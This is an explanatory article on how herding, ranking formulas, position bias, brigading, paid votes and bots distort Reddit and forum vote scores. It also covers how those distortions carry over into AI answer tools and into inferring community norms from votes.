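Glenski and Weninger ran two similar experiments on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, one program picked the newest post on the site and a second picked the newest comment on a post that was gaining popularity. After a random delay of up to an hour, each program cast an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, the researchers recorded each post's or comment's final score and subtracted their own vote.

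| | Unnamed site, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the experiment | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Average final score after a false upvote | +25% | +11% | No significant rise |
| Average final score after a false downvote | No significant change | −5% | −37% |
| Chance of a high score after a false upvote | +30% (10 or more) | +25% (2,000 or more) | Little change |

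The results show that a false upvote can lead to more upvotes, both for comments on the unnamed site and for posts on Reddit. Readers of the unnamed site cancelled out false downvotes, but Reddit readers did not.

The most likely reason is how the two sites displayed comments. The unnamed site did not sort them by popularity, so people kept seeing comments with a false downvote and could upvote them. Reddit moves low-scoring comments down the page and by default shows only 200 in a thread, so a comment that drops out of view has few readers left to upvote it. The Reddit figures therefore reflect both herding and the effect of position, and can't be used to measure herding alone.

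Timing mattered less than the researchers expected. For posts, a vote cast an hour late had nearly the same effect as an immediate one. For comments, later upvotes had smaller effects, and after an hour's delay the effect was no longer clearly detectable.

The comment results deserve less trust than the post results. The program was supposed to choose the three treatments equally often, and the three groups of posts are almost equal in size. The comment groups, however, contain 35,704 upvoted, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 untouched comments. With nearly 100,000 comments, chance would rarely make the groups differ by more than a few hundred. Something else must have affected the group sizes, perhaps a fault in the program or the disappearance of some comments before the second visit. If comments went missing for reasons related to their votes, the 37% fall could be partly an artefact. The paper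 also gives a total of 128,316 comments, which matches the sum of the groups if the downvoted one is counted twice.

Averages are also a poor summary here. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, but a few reached the thousands, and those few can move the mean. When Glenski and Weninger used tests less sensitive to extreme scores, even the upvoted comments differed significantly from the control group.

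### An urn with two balls

The Pólya urn, a probability model, shows why early votes can matter more than later ones. The urn starts with one white ball, which stands for an upvote, and one black ball, which stands for a downvote. For each vote, a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour, which makes the next vote more likely to go the same way.

The chance that the first vote is up is 1/2. If it is, the urn now holds two white balls and one black, so the chance that the second is also up is 2/3. After two upvotes it is 3/4. The probability of three upvotes in a row is

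$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Three independent voters from an evenly divided readership would all vote up only one time in eight. The other outcomes change as well:

| Upvotes among the first three votes | Independent voters | Urn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |

Likewise, after any number of draws, every possible count of upvotes is equally likely. The share of white balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. In one run out of five it ends up below 10% or above 90%, although every run starts the same way. This is path dependence, where the result depends on the order of early events as well as the underlying conditions.

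The share still averages 50% over many runs, so this kind of herding makes individual scores erratic without pushing them all in one direction. A researcher who averages over thousands of comments could tolerate that. But the herding on the site Muchnik and colleagues studied pushed scores upward overall, and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

In the urn, adding a ball early also changes the expected outcome more than adding it late. One extra white ball before the first draw raises the expected final share of white balls from 50% to 67%. Adding it after 100 draws, when the urn is evenly split, raises that share to only 50.5%.

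Real readers also vote on their own opinions. Suppose each voter is equally likely to copy an earlier vote or express their own opinion, and that those opinions divide evenly. After 100 votes, an extra white ball at the start still adds about 3 percentage points to the expected share of white balls. If everybody copied, it would add 17 points. If nobody did, it would add half a point, only because the extra ball itself is counted in the share. In this model, the effect eventually fades as long as some people vote independently, but most comments get far fewer than 100 votes.

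### How far does quality limit chance?

The urn model leaves out quality, and good comments presumably have an advantage over bad ones. Measuring that advantage requires running the same history several times and comparing the results. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

In two experiments, 14,341 people visited Music Lab, a website built for the research, where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each experiment, some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads, the same songs and the same kind of people, so any differences between them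 larger than chance sampling would produce had to come from the visible counts.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports the values below. A song's quality was measured by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if all songs are equally popular to 1 if one song gets every download.

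| | Counts hidden | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, songs in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Gini, songs sorted by downloads when counts were shown | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Difference in a song's share between worlds, random order | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Difference in a song's share between worlds, sorted | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

An average song had a 2.1% share of the downloads, so a difference of 1.3 points is large. The sorted experiment changed the order of the songs as well as showing the counts. The effect in the random-order experiment, which is the better measure of herding alone, was clear but smaller.

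The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for songs in between. If forum comments behave similarly, a much better comment should usually outrank a much worse one despite herding, but the order of two decent comments may depend more on who voted first than on their quality.

*Leading the Herd Astray* tested whether false popularity figures could override even a clear difference in quality. In an experiment with 12,207 people, researchers inverted the songs' true popularity figures and showed the false ones to new participants. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with those figures, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

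Adding participants does not necessarily remove the effect of luck. Krumme and colleagues fitted a version of the urn model to the Music Lab data and extended it from about 2,500 listens to 100,000. The differences between worlds shrank by about 99% without visible counts, but by only about a third with them.

The same researchers found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had listened to it. This looks like an effect on attention rather than opinion, which seems to conflict with what Muchnik and colleagues found. The difference between the tasks may explain this, since people download a song to keep after hearing it, but vote on a comment quickly while they can see its score.

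Music Lab's results have held up fairly well with other people and materials. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the sorted version with 2,930 participants, most of them aged 35 or older, and got similar results. In 2020, Epstein, Groh and colleagues had 549 people vote on pictures of AI-generated hybrid animals in 16 separate worlds. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reports that showing the votes raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, by about 0.08 from a base of 0.62 and made outcomes less predictable. The team had planned for 1,000 participants and changed their measure of unpredictability after seeing how sparse the votes were, so the finding on inequality is firmer than the one on predictability.

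One experiment with only 10 songs found no social influence. Epstein and colleagues think the participants had time to try every song and so didn't need other people's choices as a guide. If they are right, herding should be weakest in short threads that people read to the end and strongest where there is too much to read.

### Does hiding the score help?

In 2013 Reddit began letting moderators hide comment scores for a set time after posting, and said the aim was to reduce bandwagon voting. A stricter version would hide a comment's score from each user until they have voted on it.

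Based on the urn model, delaying the point at which voters start copying each other could help a lot. If everyone copies from the start, the final share of upvotes has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across runs. If the first 20 people vote independently and everyone after them copies, the standard deviation falls to 14 points. Later voters still copy, but the votes they copy are closer to the readers' actual opinion.

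Most measured results come from settings where the counts stayed hidden throughout. In Music Lab's random-order experiment, hiding them lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.35 to 0.25 and the typical difference between worlds from 0.8 points to 0.5. Glenski and Weninger also describe Wu and Huberman's comparison of two platforms, one of which hid earlier ratings until a person had voted. Opinions on that platform followed regular patterns, while opinions on the platform with visible ratings tended to end up either neutral or in a polarised consensus. The platforms may have differed in other ways that could also explain this result.

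*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) found no evidence of herding among reviewers for ICML, a machine learning conference. These reviewers write their own assessments before they discuss a paper, so the result is consistent with the idea that committing to a judgement first reduces herding. But they are also experts who have spent hours on the paper, so the result may not carry over to people deciding whether to upvote or downvote a post.

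Hiding scores may reduce participation. In the list layout of the experiment with hybrid animals, people cast about 3.2 votes each when others' votes were hidden and 3.9 when they were visible. That reduction is probably acceptable for inferring norms, since the extra votes are partly caused by the display.

A hidden score can still influence people if the platform uses it to order the page. Readers are more likely to see the top comment, and they can guess that it is popular. A group can exploit this by deliberately voting early, even when scores are hidden.

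People can also follow what earlier participants wrote. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 198,275 votes from elections of Wikipedia administrators between 2003 and 2013, where voters usually give a short written reason. Later voters cited less evidence and more often wrote something like "per above", even when the researchers compared the same person across elections. The trend was stronger in contested elections than in landslides, so a lopsided count doesn't fully explain it. Once the researchers accounted for how much earlier voters had written, a voter's place in the voting order no longer mattered.

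Chen and colleagues regard hiding the running count as a secondary remedy, since voters would still see the discussion as it grew. Their measure of deference relies on word lists that they have not yet checked against human judgments, and a person who writes "per above" may have looked into the candidate carefully. Administrators elected with more deference did not turn out visibly worse. Still, eighty votes in favour may rest on only a handful of separate investigations.

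Hiding scores also doesn't change who votes. The comment that scored −80 despite 60% approval would have scored the same with the count hidden, because its negative score came from unequal turnout, not from voters copying earlier votes.

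## How does ranking turn votes into more votes?

A comment's score usually decides where it appears on the page, even when the platform hides the score. Comments near the top get more views and so collect extra votes whatever their merits, an effect called position bias. The extra votes raise their scores and help keep them near the top, creating a ranking feedback loop that would run even without herding.

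### The "hot" formula

How fast the loop runs depends on the ranking rule. For years Reddit ordered posts by a "hot" score, which Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, sets out in full. For a post with a positive score *S*, it is

$$\text{hot} = \log_{10} S + \frac{t}{45{,}000}.$$

Here *t* is the time of submission, in seconds after a fixed moment in December 2005. Newer posts have a larger *t*, so they start higher. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the score to rank as high as one submitted 12.5 hours later.

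The logarithm gives early votes most of the influence. Going from a score of 1 to 10 takes nine upvotes and helps a post as much as being submitted 12.5 hours later would. Going from 10 to 100 has the same effect but takes ninety. Mills found a matching pattern in r/funny in 2012. Posts that had risen above their starting score of 1 when he first checked them, usually within half an hour, had a 7.7% chance of reaching Reddit's front page, compared with 0.2% for posts that had fallen below 1. Quality must explain some of that gap, since funnier posts get upvotes sooner.

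Miller tried to derive the formula from first principles. Suppose a story is worth showing if the visitor will like it and has not seen it yet, and visitors reload the page at random times. With *U* upvotes, *D* downvotes and an age of *a*, the expected value of showing the story is

$$\frac{U-D}{U+D+2}\,e^{-\lambda a},$$

where λ is the rate at which people reload. Taking logarithms gives something very close to Reddit's rule, except that Reddit's rule never divides by the total number of votes. Miller objects that this favours posts that draw a lot of votes, even if many of them are negative.

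Because Reddit's rule doesn't divide by the total number of votes, exposure also feeds back into rank. If twice as many people see a post and opinions of it stay the same, it gets about twice as many upvotes and twice as many downvotes. Its score doubles, which raises its rank as much as if it had been posted about 3.8 hours later. Dividing by the total would leave its rank almost unchanged.

Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, used a different rule with the same ingredients. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Greg Stoddard gives the version from 2014:

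$$\frac{(U-1)^{0.8}}{(\text{age in hours}+2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalties}.$$

The site had no downvotes on stories. A story with 3 upvotes after half an hour ranked about the same as one with 21 upvotes after five hours, if neither was penalized.

### "Best" comment sorting

Comments need a different rule, because a good reply does not go stale as quickly as news. Sorting by score favours early comments, and sorting by share of upvotes puts a comment with one upvote and no downvotes above one that 99% of a thousand voters liked. In October 2009 Reddit adopted a compromise devised by Randall Munroe, author of the web comic xkcd. As Mills describes it, this "best" sort ranks comments by an estimate of the lowest plausible value for their true share of upvotes.

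The figure is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If *n* people have voted and a share *p* of them voted up, it is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The bound is far below *p* when there are few votes and rises towards *p* as votes accumulate. The last row below uses an example from *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019), a blog post about this rule.

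| Upvotes and downvotes | Score | Share of upvotes | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 100% | 21% |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 100% | 72% |
| 40 and 10 | 30 | 80% | 67% |
| 4,500 and 4,000 | 500 | 53% | 52% |

Sorting by score puts the most divisive comment first. The Wilson bound puts it third, ahead only of the comment with one vote.

A LessWrong post on that site's *new best comment sorting system* explains the idea as an opinion poll, in which the votes so far are a sample of the vote that would take place if everybody saw the comment. That holds only if the people who have voted resemble those who have not, which the earlier evidence on turnout gives little reason to expect. Even if voters were perfectly representative, the rule's penalty for uncertainty would put late comments at a disadvantage. A comment with few votes gets a low bound, which places it far down the page,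 where it gets few new votes. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* makes the same complaint, that early comments still stay on top.

Over four days in July 2012, Mills followed 6,652 top-level comments on 46 busy posts in r/politics. Comments tended to finish near the rank they held when he first recorded them, typically 16 minutes after they appeared, and the first 20 comments on a post had a clear advantage. He concludes that timing mattered more than quality, but he had no separate measure of quality, and a comment's rank after 16 minutes already reflects some readers' judgement of the comment.

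Late comments did sometimes rise close to the top. On one post, a comment sank to 72nd place, then received eight upvotes and no downvotes, which took it to 10th and soon to 4th. Those votes would hardly have moved it if comments had been sorted by score. Across the sample, 170 comments rose by more than 100 places and 216 fell by more than 100.

### Which rules are current?

None of these exact formulas is documented as still in use. The "hot" formula describes Reddit's code in 2015, and Mills's account of "best" sorting for comments dates from 2012. Social Media Today reports that Reddit replaced the old "best" sort for posts in its mobile home feed with a personalised one based on machine learning. Reddit's method for ranking r/popular, its feed of trending posts from across the site, is proprietary. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026)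 think it relies on a "hot" score that probably combines recency, votes and the rate of new comments, along with some measures of quality.

Old ranking rules still matter for old data, because a reward model trained on comments from 2012 learns from votes that people cast under that year's rules.

### How much does position add?

A Reddit post starts on its subreddit's "new" page. It may go on to a "rising" page and the subreddit's main page, and a few posts reach the front page of the whole site. Mills estimated how many upvotes a minute posts from two subreddits received at each stage in August and September 2012:

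| Where the post appeared | r/worldnews | r/funny |
|---|---|---|
| "New" page, top 25 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| "Rising" page, top 25 | 0.04 | 4.1 |
| Subreddit's main page, top 25 | 0.45 | 12.2 |
| Front page, places 26–50 | 6.2 | 32.7 |
| Front page, top 25 | 20.2 | 75.7 |

Vote fuzzing inflated the counts, so the ratios between voting rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. An r/worldnews post received votes about 45 times as fast at the top of Reddit's front page as at the top of the subreddit's own page. Very few people therefore decided which world news reached a very large audience.

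These ratios overstate the effect of position, because a post reaches the front page partly by being good. Stoddard made a cleaner comparison on Hacker News by taking only stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Their ranking scores were nearly identical, so whether they landed on the first page or the second depended mostly on the scores and ages of the other stories at that moment. Stories that landed on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

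An experiment can rule out post quality as the explanation by showing the same posts at different ranks. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular with ten posts each. They rotated the posts so that each appeared at every rank for some participants, and asked participants to pick one to three they would like to read more about. The odds of a post being picked were about 40% lower when it was in the bottom half of the list than when it was at the top. Only 27 participants said that position had influenced them.

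Rank made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was, so it seems to affect how much attention a post gets. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to correct votes for rank, because adjusting for exposure can't undo a change of opinion. However, the participants chose what to read and did not vote. They also had two minutes to look at ten posts, all on one screenshot. The effect of rank on attention is presumably larger in a real feed, where many people never scroll to the fiftieth post.

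The r/popular study tested on the live site whether activity raises a post's rank and whether a higher rank brings more activity. From March 2022 to February 2023, Chan, Choi and their co-authors recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes, then analysed 10,000 of them. They compared posts that were similar in age, rank, title and earlier activity. Posts that had received more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up than similar posts that had not. Posts that moved up at least one place received about 8% more comments before the next snapshot than similar posts that did not.

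The 8% gain covers only about two minutes, and posts stayed in the top 100 for six hours on average, so the effect could add up. The study measured comments, and the gain in votes could be larger or smaller. Matching also cannot rule out an outside cause, such as a breaking story that lifts both a post's rank and its comments. With other features held equal, posts with higher scores were less likely to stay near the top, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that their models lack something important.

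### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Suppose 1,000 people visit a page with two comments, and each comment would earn a vote from 10% of the people who see it. The first comment is at the top, where 80% of visitors see it, while 20% see the second. The first therefore gets 80 votes from 800 viewers, and the second gets 20 from 200.

Judging by votes, the first comment is four times as popular. Dividing each total by the chance of being seen removes the difference:

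$$\frac{80}{0.8} = 100 \qquad\qquad \frac{20}{0.2} = 100$$

Each comment would have received 100 votes if all 1,000 visitors had seen it, because each appeals to 10% of its viewers. But the second comment has only a quarter as many viewers as the first. If comments are ranked by raw vote counts, the second would have to appeal to more than 40% of its viewers to overtake the first, so it would stay in second place even if it appealed to 30%.

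This method is inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the chance that the data include an observation. Each vote counts as one divided by the chance that a visitor saw the item in the place it then occupied:

$$\text{corrected votes} = \sum_{\text{votes}} \frac{1}{\text{chance of being seen at that position}}$$

A vote at the top counts as 1.25 and a vote in second place counts as 5, based on the comment's position when the vote was cast. If the first comment spends half the day in each place, it gets 40 votes at the top and 10 in second place, and the corrected total is 40 × 1.25 + 10 × 5, which is again 100. Weighting all 50 votes by its final position would instead give 62.5 or 250, depending on where it ended the day. Many public datasets contain only a final score, so nobody can apply the correction to them properly.

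Upvotes and downvotes need the same weights. While a comment stays in one place, the weights cancel out of the share of its votes that are upvotes. Position therefore distorts that share much less than it distorts the score, which is a good reason to prefer the share where a platform publishes it.

### How to estimate that chance

The 80% and 20% were given in the example. In practice somebody has to estimate them.

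Random reordering is the most direct way to measure the effect of position. If a platform shows the two comments in random order to each visitor, both spend equal time at the top, so any difference in total votes between the two places must come from position. In the example, the top place would bring four times as many votes as the second. The rotation in the r/popular experiment works the same way. Participants made 628 selections at rank 1 and 426 at rank 10, about 68% as many.

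Reordering posts gives some visitors a worse page. Chan and colleagues suggest shuffling only the first few posts, and acknowledge that even this may conflict with the goal of keeping a platform predictable.

Researchers outside the company can sometimes use an instrumental variable instead, which is something that changes an item's position but has no other effect on its votes. Competition on Hacker News is close to one, because a story that arrives at a quiet moment starts on a higher page than an equally good story that arrives at a busy one. Suppose that 60% of stories start on the first page at quiet moments and 20% at busy ones, and that their final vote totals average 30 and 14. At quiet moments, an extra 40% of stories start on the first page and the average is 16 votes higher, so starting there adds 16 / 0.4 = 40 votes.

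That calculation fails if quiet moments affect votes in another way. For example, fewer stories may arrive at night, when fewer readers are awake to vote. Stoddard controlled for the time and day of submission for reasons like this. The result also applies only to stories that competition could push from one page to another, which excludes any story outstanding enough that it might reach the first page at any hour.

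A third approach follows the same item as it moves. Stoddard recorded votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014 and fitted the model

$$\text{expected votes on item } i \text{ in position } j = e^{p_j} \times e^{q_i}.$$

The model explains a story's votes by the exposure its position gives it and by its appeal. If a story gets 12 votes in ten minutes in third place and 4 in ten minutes in twentieth place, the model attributes the threefold difference to position. It also includes terms for the story's age and displayed score, because interest fades and visible scores can lead voters to follow the crowd.

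When votes are the only data, reordering, instruments and this model all give only relative exposure. They can show that the top place gets four times as many viewers as the second, but not whether the figures are 80% and 20% or 40% and 10%. Relative exposure is enough to compare items, but calculating what proportion of viewers voted requires a record of views.

### When the correction fails

Weighting cannot recover votes on a comment nobody saw, because there are no votes to weight. If only a few people see a comment, the weighted estimate is unreliable. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 visitors see a third comment with the same 10% appeal. It gets one vote on average, and each vote counts as 100, so the estimate is right on average. But in more than a third of cases the comment gets no votes and the estimate is zero, and in others it is 200 or 300. The second comment's estimate of 100 is also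 noisier than the first's, with a standard error of about 22 compared with 11.

If a researcher misjudges how many visitors saw a comment, the corrected vote total will also be wrong. If only 10% of visitors saw the second comment, it would get about 10 votes, and a researcher who assumed 20% saw it would calculate a corrected total of 50 instead of 100.

The most serious difficulty is that people who read to the bottom may have different tastes from those who don't. Suppose the 200 visitors who see the second comment are regulars who read everything, and 30% of them vote for it. Only 5% of the other 800, who are casual visitors, would vote for it if they saw it. The comment gets 60 votes, which the correction turns into 300. If everyone had seen it, it would have received 60 votes from the regulars and 40 from the casual visitors, or 100 in total. The corrected estimate is three times the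 true figure because it assumes that the people who didn't see the comment would have voted like those who did. Random reordering would fix this, since casual visitors would sometimes find the second comment at the top.

Personalised feeds make it harder for outsiders to correct for a post's position, because the same post can appear in different positions for different users at the same moment. Even a perfect correction would leave out the opinions of people who don't vote.

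### Do the best posts win anyway?

Stoddard defines a post's quality as the score it would get if the site showed every post to the same number of people, with no visible scores or other social signals. Nobody can observe that score on Reddit, so he first tested his model on the Music Lab data, which include a measure of each song's quality. The model's estimates matched that measure well. He then applied the model to Reddit and Hacker News and found a large position bias, but also a surprisingly strong relationship between quality and popularity. He concludes that the most popular articles on each site are probably the best ones.

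That seems hard to reconcile with the gap between 35 votes and 5 for near-identical stories, or with a 2013 study by Eric Gilbert, which Stoddard summarises. Gilbert found that more than half of the popular images on Reddit were reposts. The same picture could get no upvotes the first time and thousands on its second or third appearance.

The findings are compatible if popularity is better evidence of voters' opinions than obscurity is. A post that reaches the top has usually pleased many voters, so its popularity is decent evidence that voters like it. A post that goes nowhere may have had no audience. Reposting gives it another chance. If a good picture has a 20% chance of catching on each time it is posted, it has about a 49% chance of catching on at least once in three attempts. Stoddard found that links that were popular elsewhere on the web were submitted to Reddit more often, which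 improves their chances of eventually being noticed there.

High scores are therefore better evidence of norms than low ones. A forum's top posts are a fair guide to what its voters like, but a model that learns to avoid whatever scored poorly will partly learn to avoid what appeared late or at a busy time.

### From ranking to AI answers

Votes now also help determine what people read without opening a thread. Reddit Answers is an AI search tool that finds relevant discussions, picks comments from them and writes a single response. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested it with 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 advice and support subreddits. They ran each question three times and collected all 14.68 million comments from the threads behind the answers.

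The median comment that the tool selected had a higher score than about 91% of the other comments in its thread, compared with about 45% for the median comment it passed over. When the researchers compared comments within the same thread and adjusted for features such as length, age and place in the thread, each standard deviation increase in score percentile was associated with 2.88 times higher odds of selection. For example, a comment with a 10% chance of selection would have about a 24% chance if its percentile were one standard deviation higher.

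Selected comments were again earlier, appearing a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Direct replies to the post made up 92% of selected comments but 53% of all comments. The answers therefore reflect the advantages that ranking gives to early, prominent comments.

These are associations, as Goyal and colleagues stress, and do not show that raising a comment's score would make the tool choose it. A comment that answers the question well is likely to earn upvotes and also to suit a search tool, and the researchers could not change scores on the live site to separate the effect of the score from that of the answer's quality. The link with visibility held up when they repeated the analysis with direct replies only and when they tested how much an unmeasured factor could matter. The tool's choices also did not simply follow the votes. Among comments with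 similar scores, positions and ages, it was still more likely to choose formal writing and less likely to choose accounts of personal experience.

Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all the comments collected but only 0.53% of those selected. That may help somebody who wants advice on a tax return, since some downvoted comments are wrong, but it misleads somebody who wants to know how far a community disagrees. The selection leaves out most of the views that voters rejected, along with comments that had too few readers to earn a vote.

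## How much voting is organised or automated?

The earlier calculations assumed that each vote came from one reader who happened to see an item and reacted to it. But some voters come because another community directed them to the item, some are paid to vote, and some are bots. Strictly, brigading is when a group arrives from elsewhere to vote on a community's content, though Reddit users also use the word for bought or automated votes. All of these votes can move a score by the same amount, but they differ in whether they express anyone's opinion.

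### Links, raids, paid votes and bots

Suppose the comment that 10,000 people read has 120 upvotes, 75 downvotes and a score of 45. Somebody then links to it from an unfriendly subreddit, and 400 people follow the link. Nobody has asked them to vote. If 10% of them do, and nine in ten of those vote down, the comment gains 4 upvotes and 36 downvotes and its score falls to 13. These visitors are real readers expressing their own opinions. Their votes are an error if the claim is about members of the subreddit where the comment was posted, but not if it is about everyone who read the comment. An outsider can often find the link, but can't tell which votes came through it.

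In a coordinated raid, people agree beforehand how to vote, so nearly all of them do. Eighty raiders who downvote the comment take its score to −35. Only about 2% of ordinary readers voted, so it would take roughly 4,100 of them to cast as many votes. If the raiders organised in a private chat, there is no public link, and an outsider sees only a falling score, which could just as well come from an uncoordinated influx.

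People who sell votes don't need to have an opinion about a comment or even read it. Forty paid upvotes would raise a comment's score from 45 to 85 without changing anyone's view, so they distort the inferred norms whichever population is being studied. Paid votes are also hard to detect, because the voters may be real people with ordinary accounts.

Automated accounts affect a score in the same way as paid voters, but one operator can run a great many of them. The platform is much more likely than an outsider to detect them, since it can see how quickly an account acts and what else it votes on. Mills could pick out a possible bot only because Reddit had given him its log. Public posting histories are of limited help. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) points out that people also post in repetitive, bot-like ways. Reddit also now lets users hide their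 histories, and moderators have seen bot farms take advantage of this, according to PPC Land (2026).

A manipulation campaign also harms posts it doesn't target. Manning's (2015) thesis on manipulation at Reddit, *Dig a little deeper and it gets weirder*, defines the practice as making some content more prominent at the expense of the rest. Space at the top of a page is limited, so a post that gets there on fake votes pushes another one down.

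### Conflicts between subreddits

Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, looked for raids in Reddit's public record from January 2014 to April 2017. They found 137,113 cases in which a post in one subreddit linked to a post in another. Under each linked post, they counted comments by people who had recently been active in the linking subreddit but not in the other one. These comments increased 8.8-fold from the 12 hours before the link to the 12 hours after it. Threads grow anyway, so the researchers compared each linked post with an unlinked one from the same subreddit and about the same time, where the increase was 1.6-fold.

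They counted any increase above 1.6-fold as a "mobilisation", which gave 22,075 cases, or 16% of the links. A classifier trained on human labels judged the linking post hostile in 1,809 of these cases, so only about 1.3% of all links led to a hostile influx.

That figure may well be too low. The classifier labelled 8% of links as hostile and was right about 80% of the time in testing. If it did equally well on the rest of the data, 20% of its labels were wrong. Even if all its "hostile" labels were wrong, they would account for only 8 of those 20 percentage points, so at least 12% of links would be hostile ones it missed. The study also leaves out raids organised outside Reddit. On the other hand, a quiet thread can pass the 1.6-fold threshold by chance, for example by going from one comment to two.

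Fewer than 1% of the linking communities started 74% of the hostile mobilisations, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. Excluding threads with links from a few communities would therefore remove most of the known cases from a dataset. But the list of communities would need regular updates, because the focus of conflict shifts over time. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (Datta and Adar, 2018) found this shift by tracing conflicts through the way subreddits reward and sanction individual users.

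The two communities tended to discuss similar subjects from different points of view, as r/mensrights and r/againstmensrights do. Hostile visitors are therefore most likely to turn up where people disagree about norms, which is also where researchers would most like to trust the votes.

People who posted the links were very active in their own subreddit, but people who followed the links were not. Only 17% of the followers' recent comments were in the linking subreddit, compared with 30% for similar members who did not follow the links. If the followers voted as well as commented, their votes would be weak evidence even of the linking subreddit's norms.

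These findings cover only comments. Voting takes less effort, so hostile visitors may well vote more often than they comment. One of the linking posts complained that people on its side were getting heavily downvoted in the other subreddit, which comes close to asking readers to vote. Moderators removed 20.5% of the comments in the targeted threads, compared with 0.8% in the matched ones. They can't remove votes, so a thread's scores may still include the raiders' votes even when its text shows few traces of the raid.

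Some visitors also stayed, and over the following month people from the linking subreddit commented more in the community they had attacked, while its own members commented less. Kumar and colleagues call this "colonization". A raid can therefore change whose norms are reflected in votes cast after it ends. Members stayed more active where they had argued with the visitors directly, though that doesn't prove that arguing kept them active.

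### Why deleting a fake vote does not undo it

Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of fake votes by raising the upvote counts of posts in political and non-political subreddits (*Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*). The boosted posts received more upvotes and replies, according to the summary in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* by Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024). This fits Glenski and Weninger's experiment with random upvotes on Reddit posts.

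Deleting fake votes does not remove the genuine votes they attracted. Suppose a post would have received 50 upvotes without help, but ten fake upvotes move it up the page, where it attracts 30 more genuine ones. After the platform deletes the ten fake votes, the post still has 80. Searching for more fake votes will not correct this, because the extra 30 came from real readers.

Fake approval may also affect what people post. Lambert and colleagues analysed 11 million Reddit posts and compared users who had received many upvotes, or a paid award called gold, with similar users who had not. The rewarded users then posted slightly more often, and their later posts scored 57% higher. The researchers didn't separate genuine upvotes from fake ones, but recipients usually can't tell them apart either, because votes are anonymous. A successful campaign of fake votes could therefore help to create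 a norm that didn't exist when the votes were cast.

### Planting opinions for chatbots to repeat

Some campaigns have political aims. In 2018 Reddit published a list of 944 accounts it suspected of belonging to a Russian influence operation. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* reports that 662 of them had zero karma, while a few had very high totals. These totals don't show how the accounts voted.

AI chatbots often cite Reddit as a source of candid opinion, and both OpenAI and Google's parent company pay for access to its content. This gives marketers another reason to manipulate what appears there. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* describes how some brands plant posts and comments in the hope that a chatbot will repeat them as real people's views. One agency founder said that ChatGPT had cited some of her firm's posts within a day, though Reddit has since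 removed some of them. The Financial Times' *Reddit CEO pledges site will remain "written by humans"* reports that other brands were considering a more open approach, using official business accounts for the same purpose.

A marketer who plants a comment on Reddit also has a reason to fake votes for it. Reddit Answers tends to pick comments with high scores, so the marketer could reasonably expect the votes to help. Social Media Today suggests that upvote manipulation could be the most influential part of the problem.

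Digg, an older link-sharing site where members vote on stories, closed its relaunched site in March 2026, little more than a year after announcing its comeback. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next*, the company says that spammers noticed that links from the site still affected Google's rankings, and that bots arrived within hours of the beta launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but concluded that it could not trust the votes on its site.

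Digg blamed both bots and its failure to win a place against established platforms, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026), and it had some incentive to stress the cause outside its control. Young sites are also more exposed to fake votes because they have fewer genuine ones. Two hundred fake votes are a sixth of the total if there are 1,000 genuine votes, but only 0.2% if there are 100,000. Digg's experience is therefore better evidence of the risk to small communities, including small subreddits, than of how much voting is fake elsewhere.

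### What Reddit has disclosed

On June 16, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the site revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day. Reddit repeated the figure in a July 6 post about using language models to find spam.

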